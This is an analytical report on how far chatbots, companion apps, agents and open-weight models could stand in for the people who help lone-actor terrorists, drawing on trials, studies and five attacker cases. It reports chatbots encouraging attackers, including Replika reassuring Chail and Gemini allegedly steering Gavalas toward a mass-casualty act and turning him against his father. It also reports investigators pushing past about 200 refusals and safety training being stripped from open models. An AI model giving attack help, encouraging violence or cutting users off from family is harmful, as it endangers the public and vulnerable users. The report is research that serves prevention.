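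Comparing novices who use models with experts is a closer test of whether AI can replace the people an attacker would consult. For four sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues also had scores from specialists who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with models outscored the specialists on three. The specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Even so, on questions that can be asked and answered in writing, a novice with a model may do as well as a novice who can telephone a specialist.

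The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. The novices presumably asked the wrong questions or rejected correct answers. Beginners in the laboratory had a similar problem because they couldn't easily tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested the wrong supplies for one of the tasks. People with models made their first requests sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right supplies.

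Neither trial had a group with a human adviser. In the laboratory trial, the researchers blocked email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post on them. The trial therefore tested whether a model helps people in a situation much like that of a lone attacker who knows nobody. To learn how much of a human helper's work a model can do, the researchers would have needed a third group who could call an experienced technician.

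Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released better models than any used in the two trials. These probably make fewer of the mistakes that led beginners to seek the wrong supplies, so the laboratory result may well understate what a novice could do with a current system. But that is not enough reason to assume that the gap between written and practical work has closed, because the older models already did well on written tests. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and o3 was one of the models used in the laboratory that summer.

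It is also unclear how closely the biology tasks resemble anything a typical lone attacker would attempt. Planning an attack mostly involves asking questions and getting written answers, and models helped most with that kind of task. But many attacks require far less knowledge than the tasks in either trial, so a model has less to add.

### Skills that people learn only by doing

Tacit skill includes knowing how hard to press or what a healthy sample looks like. Written instructions leave it out, often because the writer no longer notices using it. A good chatbot answer leaves it out too.

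In the laboratory trial, people in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey this kind of knowledge better than text. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less confident in them, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped. People who have never relied on a chatbot for practical work may therefore expect too much of it.

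About 60% of the participants uploaded pictures to show the models what they were doing, but those who uploaded more pictures were not more successful at growing cells, and neither were those who used the models more. Hong and colleagues think better interfaces, such as augmented reality, might eventually help models teach skills by demonstration. A system that watched a beginner's hands and interrupted at the right moment would do much more of an instructor's job than one that waits for a question.

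The trial also suggests that people can learn a tacit skill through practice, without a teacher. Experts had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI managed it using videos, web pages and repeated attempts. The British police files are consistent with this, since far more of those attackers had learned online than from hands-on training.

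AI can help people do better at a task without teaching them to do it better on their own. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with a board game in which players try to hold as many of the 64 discs as possible. The 111 people with an AI assistant finished with about 27 discs on average, compared with about 22 for the 100 people without one. When everyone then played without help, those who had used the assistant led by only a quarter of a disc per game, which could easily be due to chance.

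For planning, this may not matter, because an attacker can go back to the chatbot whenever he needs it. It matters more for skills he would have to use quickly or with both hands occupied. The experiment used a board game, which depends on thinking, so it did not directly test manual skill, where a text-based assistant would presumably teach even less.

Many lone attackers could get a demonstration without an accomplice, as those who took firearms courses did. Anyone who can pay for a lesson doesn't need a chatbot to replace the teacher. A chatbot would give explanations to people who can't pay or are afraid of attracting attention, but they would still have to practise alone.

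### How Boko Haram used AI

The most detailed account of AI in terrorist operations concerns an organised group. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram factions in north-eastern Nigeria and published her findings in July 2026. ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. If that is right, much of what they described involved models even older than those in the laboratory trial.

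According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions used chatbots before, during and after operations. Members asked for help identifying captured equipment, fixing weapons, improving explosives and deciding how to deploy fighters, and afterwards asked what had gone wrong. One member said that whenever people did not clearly understand something, "they would ask the AI".

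Members could describe a failure to the AI, get a suggestion, try it and come back, as they could with a coach but not with a manual. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a former fighter told Juelich "trial and error can kill you", whereas AI "gives you accuracy". This suggests why troubleshooting might be more useful than the original instructions, at least to people who work with dangerous things.

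The AI's accuracy was limited. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction consulted AI about copying a motorcycle stunt from a film. Eight fighters succeeded and 18 died in training. It is unknown whether they would have done better with a human stunt instructor, but an instructor who was present might have stopped the exercise after the first few deaths.

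Interviewees believed that AI had made their explosives more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and Juelich doesn't claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members may also credit the new tool with improvements that came from experience. They are still better placed than most people to know how the group worked, and several described the same practices.

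A lone attacker would lack much of what made AI useful to these factions. Foreign jihadists came to the camps to teach commanders how to use it, and around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. Both factions set up special units with their own devices and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to commanders or the unit, whose members asked the chatbot and sent back an answer.

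In Boko Haram, AI mostly added to what human helpers supplied and didn't replace them. People taught the group to use AI, and others passed the chatbot's answers to the fighters who needed them. Someone with experience of weapons could recognise a bad suggestion before anyone acted on it, which the beginners in the laboratory trial often could not do. The group also had equipment to practise on and enough members to carry on after losing 18 of them. A lone attacker has no one to check the chatbot's answers, and a serious mistake may ruin his plan or kill him.

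A lone attacker might still gain more from a correct answer, because he has no experienced comrade to ask. But without an organisation, practical help is harder to use, and some advice, such as how many fighters to send, is of no use to him. He may also have fewer reasons to hold back. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that groups with close ties to a local population risk alienating the people they depend on if they kill indiscriminately. Most lone attackers depend on nobody in that way.

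### Material help

A chatbot can tell a user what kinds of materials he needs and how people usually get them, and some of the plans in the GAO tests included advice on buying supplies. This advice is still help with planning, because the user has to find the money, deal with the seller and store the goods himself.

The tests and trials mostly leave out whether someone could obtain the materials and a laboratory. GAO's experts assessed whether the plans would work, and Hong and colleagues excluded both acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. The beginners in their trial chose from an existing inventory. An attacker who needed a laboratory would first have to obtain one, which could be harder than anything in the trial.

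Better skills would therefore not increase the number of attacks in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of the trial, in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecast is opinion about a hypothetical result, but it fits the argument in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle and that material and organisational barriers remain.

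A chatbot can't supply physical goods, and how much that matters depends on the attack. Most of the people in the 2018 study had no recorded help with preparation, so they evidently bought, made or already owned what they used, and this limitation would not have stopped them. It matters for someone who lacks the money or wants something that shops won't sell him. Remote coaches could sometimes arrange weapons or cash for such a person through other members of the organisation, but a chatbot has no such contacts. An AI agent that can make purchases could place an order for him, but he would still have to pay, and the seller could refuse or call the police.

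## What memory, agents and open-weight models would change

Most of the chatbots in these tests started out knowing nothing about the user and could only reply. By late 2026, people could also get assistants that keep notes on them, speak aloud, carry out tasks and start conversations, and could download models that came close to the best commercial ones. These developments affect different functions that other people serve for attackers, and some could strengthen restraint as well as assistance.

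### Memory, voice and company

Someone who eggs on a friend usually knows that friend's history, such as who humiliated him and when. Chatbots can now imitate this by storing information between sessions. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent that remembers users' preferences, keeps working after they close the app and makes unprompted suggestions. A model with these features could bring up a grievance after the user had stopped thinking about it. It could also detect that he had become angrier over the past month, which a model with no memory of earlier sessions can't do.

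In the best trial so far, giving an AI access to earlier conversations didn't change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder, and gave only some people the version with memory. But there wasn't much to remember after a month of short chats, so this is a weak test of what years of stored conversation might do.

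Warmth mattered more. On 100-point scales, people who had the warmer versions felt about 10 points better understood than people who had the colder ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. The warmer versions' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at parting kept rising. Yet warmth increased people's reliance on the AI, which includes acting on its advice, by less than 3 points, so people can evidently become fond of a model without becoming much more likely to do what it suggests.

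ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse also lets people speak with an animated avatar of their choice. There is even less evidence on voice than on memory. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. Both the format and people's initial trust in the chatbot influenced how emotionally dependent they became. These findings don't show that a spoken justification for killing persuades better than a written one.

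Estimates of how many people use AI for company depend heavily on the question asked. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI socially or emotionally. Of these, 31% consider it a friend and 38% would feel a personal loss without it. Among Americans aged 18 to 28, 23% have used AI as a friend, according to EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work*. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in four countries have discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, though 68% find it easy to discuss things with friends.

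Most people who use AI socially seem to use it in addition to human company. In the Elon survey, 59% of them would still rather talk to friends or family, and 11% would rather talk to the AI. That 11%, about 3% of all American adults online, are the most likely to be replacing people with AI. They may not get what they need from it. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that talking to chatbots didn't make them less lonely.

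Attachment to a chatbot is far too common to indicate radicalisation. Going by the Elon figures, about 8% of American adults online regard an AI as a friend. That is many millions of people, while the database of domestic terrorism offenders contains about 16 attackers a year. Attachment also has no political content of its own, since someone can be devoted to a companion that talks mostly about films or to one that argues against violence.

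A simulation in The Defence Horizon Journal gives another reason to treat closeness and agreement separately. On the companion app Ourdream AI, the researcher played users who moved step by step towards violence, and set the companion's personality to submissive, neutral or dominant. Submissive companions tended to steer the conversation towards the relationship. On a scale where 5 meant going along with the user throughout, they averaged 0.43, against 1.81 for dominant ones. About 28% of all conversations reached explicit violence without the companion actively discouraging it, but companions mostly pushed back against far-right and misogynist users. The researcher tested only one app and ran each combination three times, so the differences between ideologies may not hold elsewhere.

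Attachment may matter more through its effect on other relationships. In the interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described AI companions that expressed needs and made users feel responsible for meeting them. This made some users rely more on the AI and may have kept some from seeking support elsewhere. When one woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. That was fairly harmless, but a chatbot that sided in the same way with a user whose brother objected to their talk of violence would weaken a restraint on that user, even if it never mentioned an ideology.

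If memory strengthens encouragement, a chatbot should agree more with aggrieved users after several months of use than after an hour, and more with its memory on than off. To show that chatbots replace other people, researchers would also need evidence about users' other relationships. They could look for people who lose touch with a radical milieu, or never find one, but stay committed to the cause while they talk to a chatbot.

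### Agents that browse and buy

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. Meta's Muse reached a large public sooner, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in the six weeks after its launch, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Shopping is its most common use, and the average purchase is over $200.

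Agents would mainly add persistence to planning. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Meta's announcement, which describes an agent that draws up a plan for a user's goal and "then advances the work on its own". Intentions to attack often fade, and an agent that kept working on a plan might keep someone engaged through a week when he would otherwise have lost interest. This is speculation, and it assumes the agent would accept the goal. Agents also have to come back to the user with questions, which gives him repeated chances to stop.

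A person who gives material help contributes something of his own, such as money, a vehicle or an afternoon's work, while an agent spends the user's money through the user's accounts. The agent takes over some of the effort of obtaining things, but several obstacles remain.

Payment is the kind of help an agent changes most, although it doesn't help someone without money. Muse pays through the payment company Stripe. Constantin describes a separate system that stops the agent and asks before it does anything consequential, and says every action is recorded. AARP reports that an earlier ChatGPT agent also asked before buying anything or sending an email, and that OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. Such controls can fail. OpenAI's Operator, another early agent, once spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist who had not expected it to.

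Identity checks may become stricter for agents than for people. When a seller has to know who the buyer is, an agent can only pass on its user's identity. Hasmord's *Check IDs Before Checking Out* (2026), a company blog post and so a weak source, describes a "Know Your Agent" scheme involving Visa and Mastercard that lets merchants ask who sent an agent and whether a person approved the charge. Amazon has refused Muse access to its site. However, Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for agents that deal with businesses, so shops will probably become less likely to turn agents away simply for being agents, though they would still check the buyer.

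Delivery hardly changes, because someone still has to receive the goods at a real address. Physical work doesn't change at all, because the attacker still has to carry, store and practise with whatever he has bought, and travel to the target. Terry Nichols could help McVeigh with this kind of work in person, which no consumer agent can do.

The best evidence that an agent had replaced human help would be a case in which it obtained something the attacker had tried and failed to get, or kept a plan going after he had dropped it. An order he could easily have placed himself would show only that the agent saved him some time. These agents have more than 10 million users, so investigators will sooner or later find one on an attacker's phone, but its presence alone won't prove much.

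### Agents that look for recruits

The agents sold by OpenAI and Meta act on behalf of the potential attacker, but extremists could also run agents that approach other people. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026), published by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, is the fullest argument about this second use.

Yeo argues that a human recruiter can give personal attention to only a limited number of people because it takes a lot of work. One such recruiter was Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State in Syria, who built a following on Facebook and Telegram with an informal manner and a reputation for religious authority. He reportedly helped to radicalise people involved in a 2016 attack on a bar in Malaysia. An AI agent can divide a large task among other agents, so Yeo envisages "agentic proselytisers" that would find people vulnerable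 to radicalisation, approach them under invented identities, keep up a personal conversation with each and direct them to private extremist communities.

Parts of this already exist. The experiments with conspiracy theories showed that AI systems can change people's beliefs in conversation. A media outlet that supports Islamic State appears to have used AI in 2023 to transcribe and translate the announcement of its leader's death. But Yeo finds no evidence so far that anyone has made organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. Selecting vulnerable strangers, writing a credible first message and maintaining a supply of working fake accounts are all projections.

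The article is inconsistent about how close this is. Yeo first writes that such agents are "no longer merely a theoretical possibility", but later lists credible first contact and access to accounts as conditions for technical feasibility. Ordinary consumer agents already fill in forms and send emails, so writing to strangers is probably easier than winning the trust of someone who has never heard of the sender and has reason to fear an undercover officer.

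If it worked, an agent of this kind could supply the authority that an ordinary chatbot lacks. Someone who believed he was writing to an Islamic State member in Syria might give the agent the same authority that Junaid Hussain had. For him, the agent would have replaced a human recruiter. Once he joined a private group, however, its members would provide much of the encouragement and sense of belonging.

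Yeo proposes a legal ban on unsolicited contact by AI agents, even for harmless purposes, and wants social media platforms to check more carefully that a real person is behind each account. The ban would block many legitimate uses, such as an agent that writes to a company to negotiate a bill, and extremists would presumably ignore it. Account checks seem more promising because they don't depend on the recruiter's cooperation.

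To confirm the forecast, platform records or a prosecution would have to show that software chose whom to contact and started the conversations, and that some of those people became more committed as a result. Mass messaging by extremist accounts wouldn't be enough evidence.

### Models that run without a provider

When someone runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider can refuse his requests, keep a log or report him, which removes one possible source of restraint. This affects every kind of help that text can provide, including encouragement, company, planning and the explanation of skills. Meta also plans to offer a version of Muse whose conversations it can't see. The model could still refuse requests, but Meta couldn't see the conversations to report them.

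Developers train most open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, and some do it well. The open-weight model Falcon3 ranked among the safest models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, alongside Claude. But other people can remove this training after release, and nobody can recall the altered copies. The two altered models in that benchmark complied with nearly every request. In the GAO tests, investigators had to get past about 200 refusals and safer suggestions on one platform. Using an altered model of the same ability would take much less patience, which impulsive attackers tend to lack.

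How soon such a model will exist depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another index and finds a lag of two to three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. All these estimates are under a year, so if the lag holds, downloadable models as capable as the ones GAO used in its spring 2026 tests should exist by early 2027.

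A lone person may be further behind the frontier than this, because the largest open-weight models need more computing power than a home machine usually has. But the lag hardly matters for encouragement, because models that could agree with a bitter person have been free to download for years.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that there is less for anyone to unlock later. This might limit the specialised help a model can give an attacker, although general progress in AI could outweigh the effect. Filtering would do little to stop a model from encouraging an attacker, because encouragement takes no special knowledge.

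Tech Against Terrorism favours testing open models before release and acting where people distribute altered versions, rather than a ban. These measures would make altered models harder to find, but wouldn't affect copies that people already have.

The evidence to look for is a case in which a local model on an attacker's seized computer answered questions a commercial chatbot had refused, and the attacker then acted on the answers. Finding a local model installed would not by itself show that it contributed to the attack, because many hobbyists install them out of curiosity.

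### Present and near-future supply

The forecasts in the table run to about the end of 2028. They assume that models keep improving and that current safeguards neither collapse nor become much stronger. The last column gives the confidence in each judgement.

| Function | What models supply now | What they could plausibly supply by late 2028 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement and justification | Ready agreement from some products; moral permission rarely from mainstream ones; hardly any authority | Agreement that builds on months of memory; permission from altered open-weight models; borrowed authority from agents that pose as people | High for agreement, moderate for permission, low for borrowed authority |
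| Belonging and status | Company and praise at any hour; no standing among other people | More convincing company through voice and avatars; introductions to groups, where people would still confer the status | Moderate for company, high that status will still come from people |
| Planning help | Specific plans, with some errors about real places | Agents that follow a plan through; similar advice from open-weight models, with few refusals | High for advice, moderate for follow-through |
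| Skills | Good explanations and troubleshooting; little measured gain in practical work | Live correction through a camera for some tasks; practice still necessary | Moderate now, low for live correction |
| Material help | Advice on buying, and ordinary purchases with the user's own money | Easier purchases from more shops; no money, storage space or labour of their own | High |
| Restraint | Arguments against violence from most mainstream chatbots; referrals by some providers | Earlier and better intervention in some commercial products; none from altered models on a user's own computer | Low for the overall direction, high for altered models |

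## Checking the record of attackers who used AI

By late 2026, courts, police forces and reporters had described enough attackers who used AI that these forecasts could be compared with real cases. But there are few cases, and much of what the public knows about them comes from people with a stake in how the story is told, including the attackers.

### Three collections of cases

ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis from October 2026, covers how extremists in Europe and North America have used chatbots to prepare violence, but not propaganda. ICCT first counts "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025, then introduces an analysis of twelve without explaining the difference at that point. Both numbers could be right, since "at least eleven" allows for twelve and the twelfth plot may predate 2025, but a citation shouldn't be more exact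 than "eleven or twelve".

Some of the cases are too recent to say much about. ICCT opens with a teenager whom Montreal police arrested in August 2026 over a suspected plan to attack a school. The police allege that the teenager used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", but it isn't clear from this allegation what the AI contributed.

Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker is larger, with more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant", according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links the cases to more than 70 deaths. They include mass violence as well as terrorism, and some of the attackers did not act alone. For example, McElroy describes the organisation's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT for research before the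 explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 (*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, 2026). The word "linked" is also loose, since an attacker who asked a chatbot one trivial question and then killed ten people would presumably add ten deaths to the total.

The third collection is a database of plots and attacks from 2025, which Broekaert and Webber (2025) describe in the Small Wars Journal article *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*. They found that attackers used AI to learn things, to make pictures of their planned attacks, and to refine their tactics in conversation, which is the closest of the three to what a human adviser offers.

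The surge in the title may be real, but by 2025 more people in general were using chatbots, and police had begun checking whether attackers used them. After an explosion in Las Vegas that January, the sheriff said his department was sharing what it had learned about AI with other agencies. Detectives who have heard of one such case are more likely to check for AI in the next.

All three collections contain only cases in which somebody discovered that the attacker had used AI, so they can't show what share of attackers use it. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) identifies 74 attacks and disrupted plots. Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reports 45 attacks in the European Union in the same year, about half of which failed or were foiled. Dividing ICCT's twelve plots by the total of 119 would give a misleading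 share of 10%, because ICCT's plots cover almost two years and more countries, and the definitions differ. Europol, for instance, keeps no statistics on "nihilistic" violence, meaning violence for its own sake, and some of the attackers who used AI may belong in that category. We also can't assume that the other attackers didn't use AI, because for many of them nobody has reported whether they did.

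The collections also can't show that AI made the difference, because they include no similar attackers who didn't use AI. In an early review of three cases, GNET found no sign that AI had given anyone a capability that would have been hard to get by other means. GNET also thought it unclear whether at least two of the cases were terrorism.

### Recording who supplied what

A case is easier to judge one function at a time. For each of the six functions, the coder records whether people, AI, other media or nobody supplied it, and can list more than one supplier. The coder then records the kind of evidence for each entry separately, because the same case may combine a judge's findings on one point with a rumour on another.

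A court finding is usually the strongest evidence, since both sides had a chance to contest it. Police and prosecutors have seen the attacker's devices, but they choose what to release, and a criminal complaint is only their account. Lawyers write a lawsuit to support their client's case, although they may quote real chat logs. The reliability of a press report depends on the reporter's sources.

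Two further rules prevent most of the likely mistakes. First, coders should enter "nobody" only when there is evidence for it, such as a record of the attacker buying something himself, and otherwise enter "unknown". Chat logs stay on a phone but a conversation in a car park leaves no trace, so if coders treated every gap as "nobody", many attackers would appear to have had help only from AI. Second, if the public knows what someone asked a chatbot but not what it answered, coders should enter "asked AI", because asking for help isn't the same as getting it.

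The coder also needs the dates of the first sign of intent, the first relevant use of AI, and the attack. The coder can then judge whether AI replaced a person, added to what people supplied, or was used like a search engine.

### Chail and Gavalas

Jaswant Singh Chail's case is the oldest of the five and by far the best documented, because the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the chronology. Chail, who was 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded weapon on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had formed the plan early that year, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. In the spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get close to the royal family. In September he searched the web for information about the Queen's Christmas, and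 on 9 November he bought the weapon. He joined Replika, a companion app, on 2 December, 23 days after buying the weapon and 23 days before the attack.

The chatbot, named Sarai, therefore didn't give him the idea. According to Gizmodo, the prosecution claimed that Chail hadn't decided to act until he shared his thoughts with Sarai. He may still have been wavering, but he had already bought a weapon, so he had gone some way towards deciding.

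Chail's accounts of when he began planning the attack are unreliable. He wrote in his journal that he would remove the parts where he was lying, and one psychiatrist suspected him of changing it to make the attack look like a long-standing plan for revenge. He told another psychiatrist that he had planned it for only two or three months. Even if that is true, he started planning before he installed the app.

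The chatbot did give Chail company and some encouragement. His twin sister had left for university and his grandmother had died. He wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, the chatbot. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him that this would be all right. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether he was psychotic, but one who had treated him and one instructed by the prosecution both thought the chatbot might have encouraged him or strengthened his intentions. The judge set out these opinions without ruling on how much the chatbot had mattered.

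Chail also had encouragement from a source that the coding doesn't allow for. For years he had seen or heard three men and a woman, whom he regarded as angels, and he came to believe that the woman and the chatbot were the same. Some of the chatbot's authority over him therefore came from his earlier experiences of the woman, and few other users would have a similar history.

When Chail told the chatbot on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he had remembered this in the castle grounds and given himself up because of it, and the judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. An officer had already spotted him by then, so he may not have had much choice. Still, the same chatbot seems to have both encouraged the attack and helped to end it. His family had little chance to encourage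 or stop the attack, because he told them he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines and sent a video announcing his intention to his sister and about thirty others only four minutes before he surrendered.

The chatbot probably gave Chail company that he lacked from people. Its encouragement less clearly replaced anyone else's, because he had already bought a weapon without it. He mostly used ordinary web searches for planning.

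Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, formed his intent after he began talking to a chatbot, if his father is right. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini had directed his son to cause a "catastrophic accident" close to Miami's main airport and to leave no records or witnesses behind (O'Brien, 2026). According to the suit, he had fallen in love with the chatbot and thought it had chosen him to free it from "digital captivity" (Fortune, 2026). He allegedly drove to the site in September 2025, gave up when a truck he was expecting didn't come, and died by suicide on 2 October. Fine Day Radio reports that the conversations had lasted less than two months.

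If this is accurate, Gemini gave him company, a cause, a target and a plan. It may also have weakened the restraints on him. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports the allegation that Gemini convinced him that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset". Someone who believes that is unlikely to seek his father's advice. Gemini couldn't supply the truck, which a human accomplice might have driven to the airport.

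This would be the clearest substitution of the five, but the evidence for it is the weakest because it comes from a lawsuit, which gives one side's version. Google disputes at least part of that version, including a claim that its systems flagged the account 38 times without anyone reviewing the conversations, according to BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot*. The case is also an odd example of lone-actor terrorism, because no attack took place and the only cause involved was the chatbot's supposed liberation. The complete chat logs could confirm or refute most of the story.

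### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala

The other three attackers are known mainly for asking AI practical questions. Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, blew up a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025, having shot himself just before. Fortune (2025) reported minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer" (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*). He also said it was the first case he knew of in the United States where ChatGPT had helped someone build a device (MPR News, 2025).

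Livelsberger asked about technical matters, the law, where to buy things and how to avoid leaving his name. Tom's Hardware reports that he asked these questions over about an hour in the days before the explosion, and describes some of the answers as crucial. He may have needed them, but people had been looking up answers to questions like these for years before ChatGPT. Calling AI a game changer implies a comparison, and the police didn't say how well he would have done with a search engine.

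He was also a Green Beret who had deployed twice to Afghanistan (Fortune, 2025), so the army had already given him training that no chatbot could match. The sheriff thought he had probably intended more damage than he caused. Police were still examining his laptop, phone and watch when they announced the ChatGPT searches, and they did not say when he first thought of an attack. On this evidence, he used ChatGPT in place of a search engine.

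Guy Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, asked a chatbot technical questions too, but he also had a friend, Daniel Park, who shared his belief that people should not be born. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* alleges that Park sent Bartkus materials and paid for more shortly before the attack. Park also stayed with Bartkus for two weeks from late January, during which they ran "experiments" in a garage.

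The chatbot records that prosecutors cite date from three days before Park arrived. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that Bartkus and Park had met in online forums and had been visiting each other for at least a year. Investigators also found handwritten technical notes at Park's home, so Bartkus could perhaps have asked him the same questions later that week.

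People had some chance to intervene. Relatives knew about the experiments but raised no concerns with officials, though they may not have known their purpose. According to an FBI task force report cited by the local broadcaster KESQ, Bartkus had previously expressed ideas of attacking clinics. KESQ gives no date, so it isn't clear whether he had the idea before he consulted the chatbot.

Newsday reports that Park died in custody weeks after his arrest, so no jury will test the allegations against him. If they are broadly right, AI added a little to what a person was already supplying. Anyone who knew only about the chat records might well have coded this as AI replacing an accomplice.

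Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. The AI Incident Database separates two pieces of evidence about his use of AI. On the day of the attack, reporters had only a manifesto, attributed to the boy, whose writer claimed to have used ChatGPT. Later reports from the court case said the police had found hundreds of queries. *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, a news item reposted by MCAC, a Maryland intelligence centre, also attributes this figure to the police. Police evidence is better than an attacker's own claim, but the number of queries doesn't show what the AI answered or whether the boy learned anything from it.

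The district court found that the boy wanted to kill and to become famous for it, the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset reports. The court convicted him of three attempted murders but did not hold him criminally responsible, and he went to a psychiatric hospital. Whatever help he got from AI, he still looked to people for an audience. He had emailed his manifesto to a newspaper, GNET reports. According to Cook, he also allegedly shared it in WhatsApp groups and asked on social media for someone to keep the video of the attack for him until his release.

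MAX Security, a consultancy that summarised the media reports, says the manifesto describes a six-month plan. That would date his intent to about November 2024, but without a date for the first relevant query, we can't tell which came first. Whether he counts as a lone-actor terrorist is also debatable. GNET sees his choice of girls as targets as clear evidence of misogyny, but an EU document that Cook cites found no political motive.

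The attacker probably used AI like a search engine here too, though I am less confident of that than in the Las Vegas case. Hundreds of queries could be one long consultation, with each answer leading to the next question, which would be closer to having an adviser.

### The five cases side by side

| Function | Chail | Las Vegas | Palm Springs | Pirkkala | Gavalas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement and justification | AI and other media (court) | Unknown | People who shared his beliefs (police) | Unknown | AI (lawsuit) |
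| Belonging and status | AI, for company (court) | Unknown | A friend (police) | People, as the audience he wanted (court) | AI, for company (lawsuit) |
| Planning help | Other media, with a little from AI (court) | AI (police) | Unknown | Asked AI (police) | AI (lawsuit) |
| Skills | Nobody; he practised by himself (court) | The army (press) and AI (police) | A friend; also asked AI (police) | Asked AI (police) | Unknown |
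| Material help | Nobody; he bought his own (court) | Unknown | A friend (police) | Unknown | Nobody (lawsuit) |
| Restraint | AI (court) | Unknown | Nobody; relatives did not report him (police) | Unknown | Nobody; AI allegedly discredited his father (lawsuit) |

The label "police" also covers prosecutors' allegations. Nine of the 30 entries are unknown, seven of them in the Las Vegas and Pirkkala cases, where the public record mostly covers what the attacker typed. The entry for encouragement at Palm Springs is partly inferred, because someone can share an attacker's belief without urging him to act on it.

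AI most often gave the five attackers information. It gave none of them material help, and the one who had such help allegedly got it from a friend. AI plausibly replaced people only in the two cases where it was a companion. The judge found that one of these men had lost touch with reality, and the other man's father alleged the same of him, so their cases are a poor guide to how a chatbot would affect most users. They may be less unusual among lone attackers, since mental illness and related conditions were common among those in the English and Welsh risk assessments.

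The evidence is weaker for the larger roles attributed to AI. A court has established that Chail used a chatbot for company, but the claim that a chatbot gave another man his motive, target and plan is only an allegation in a lawsuit.

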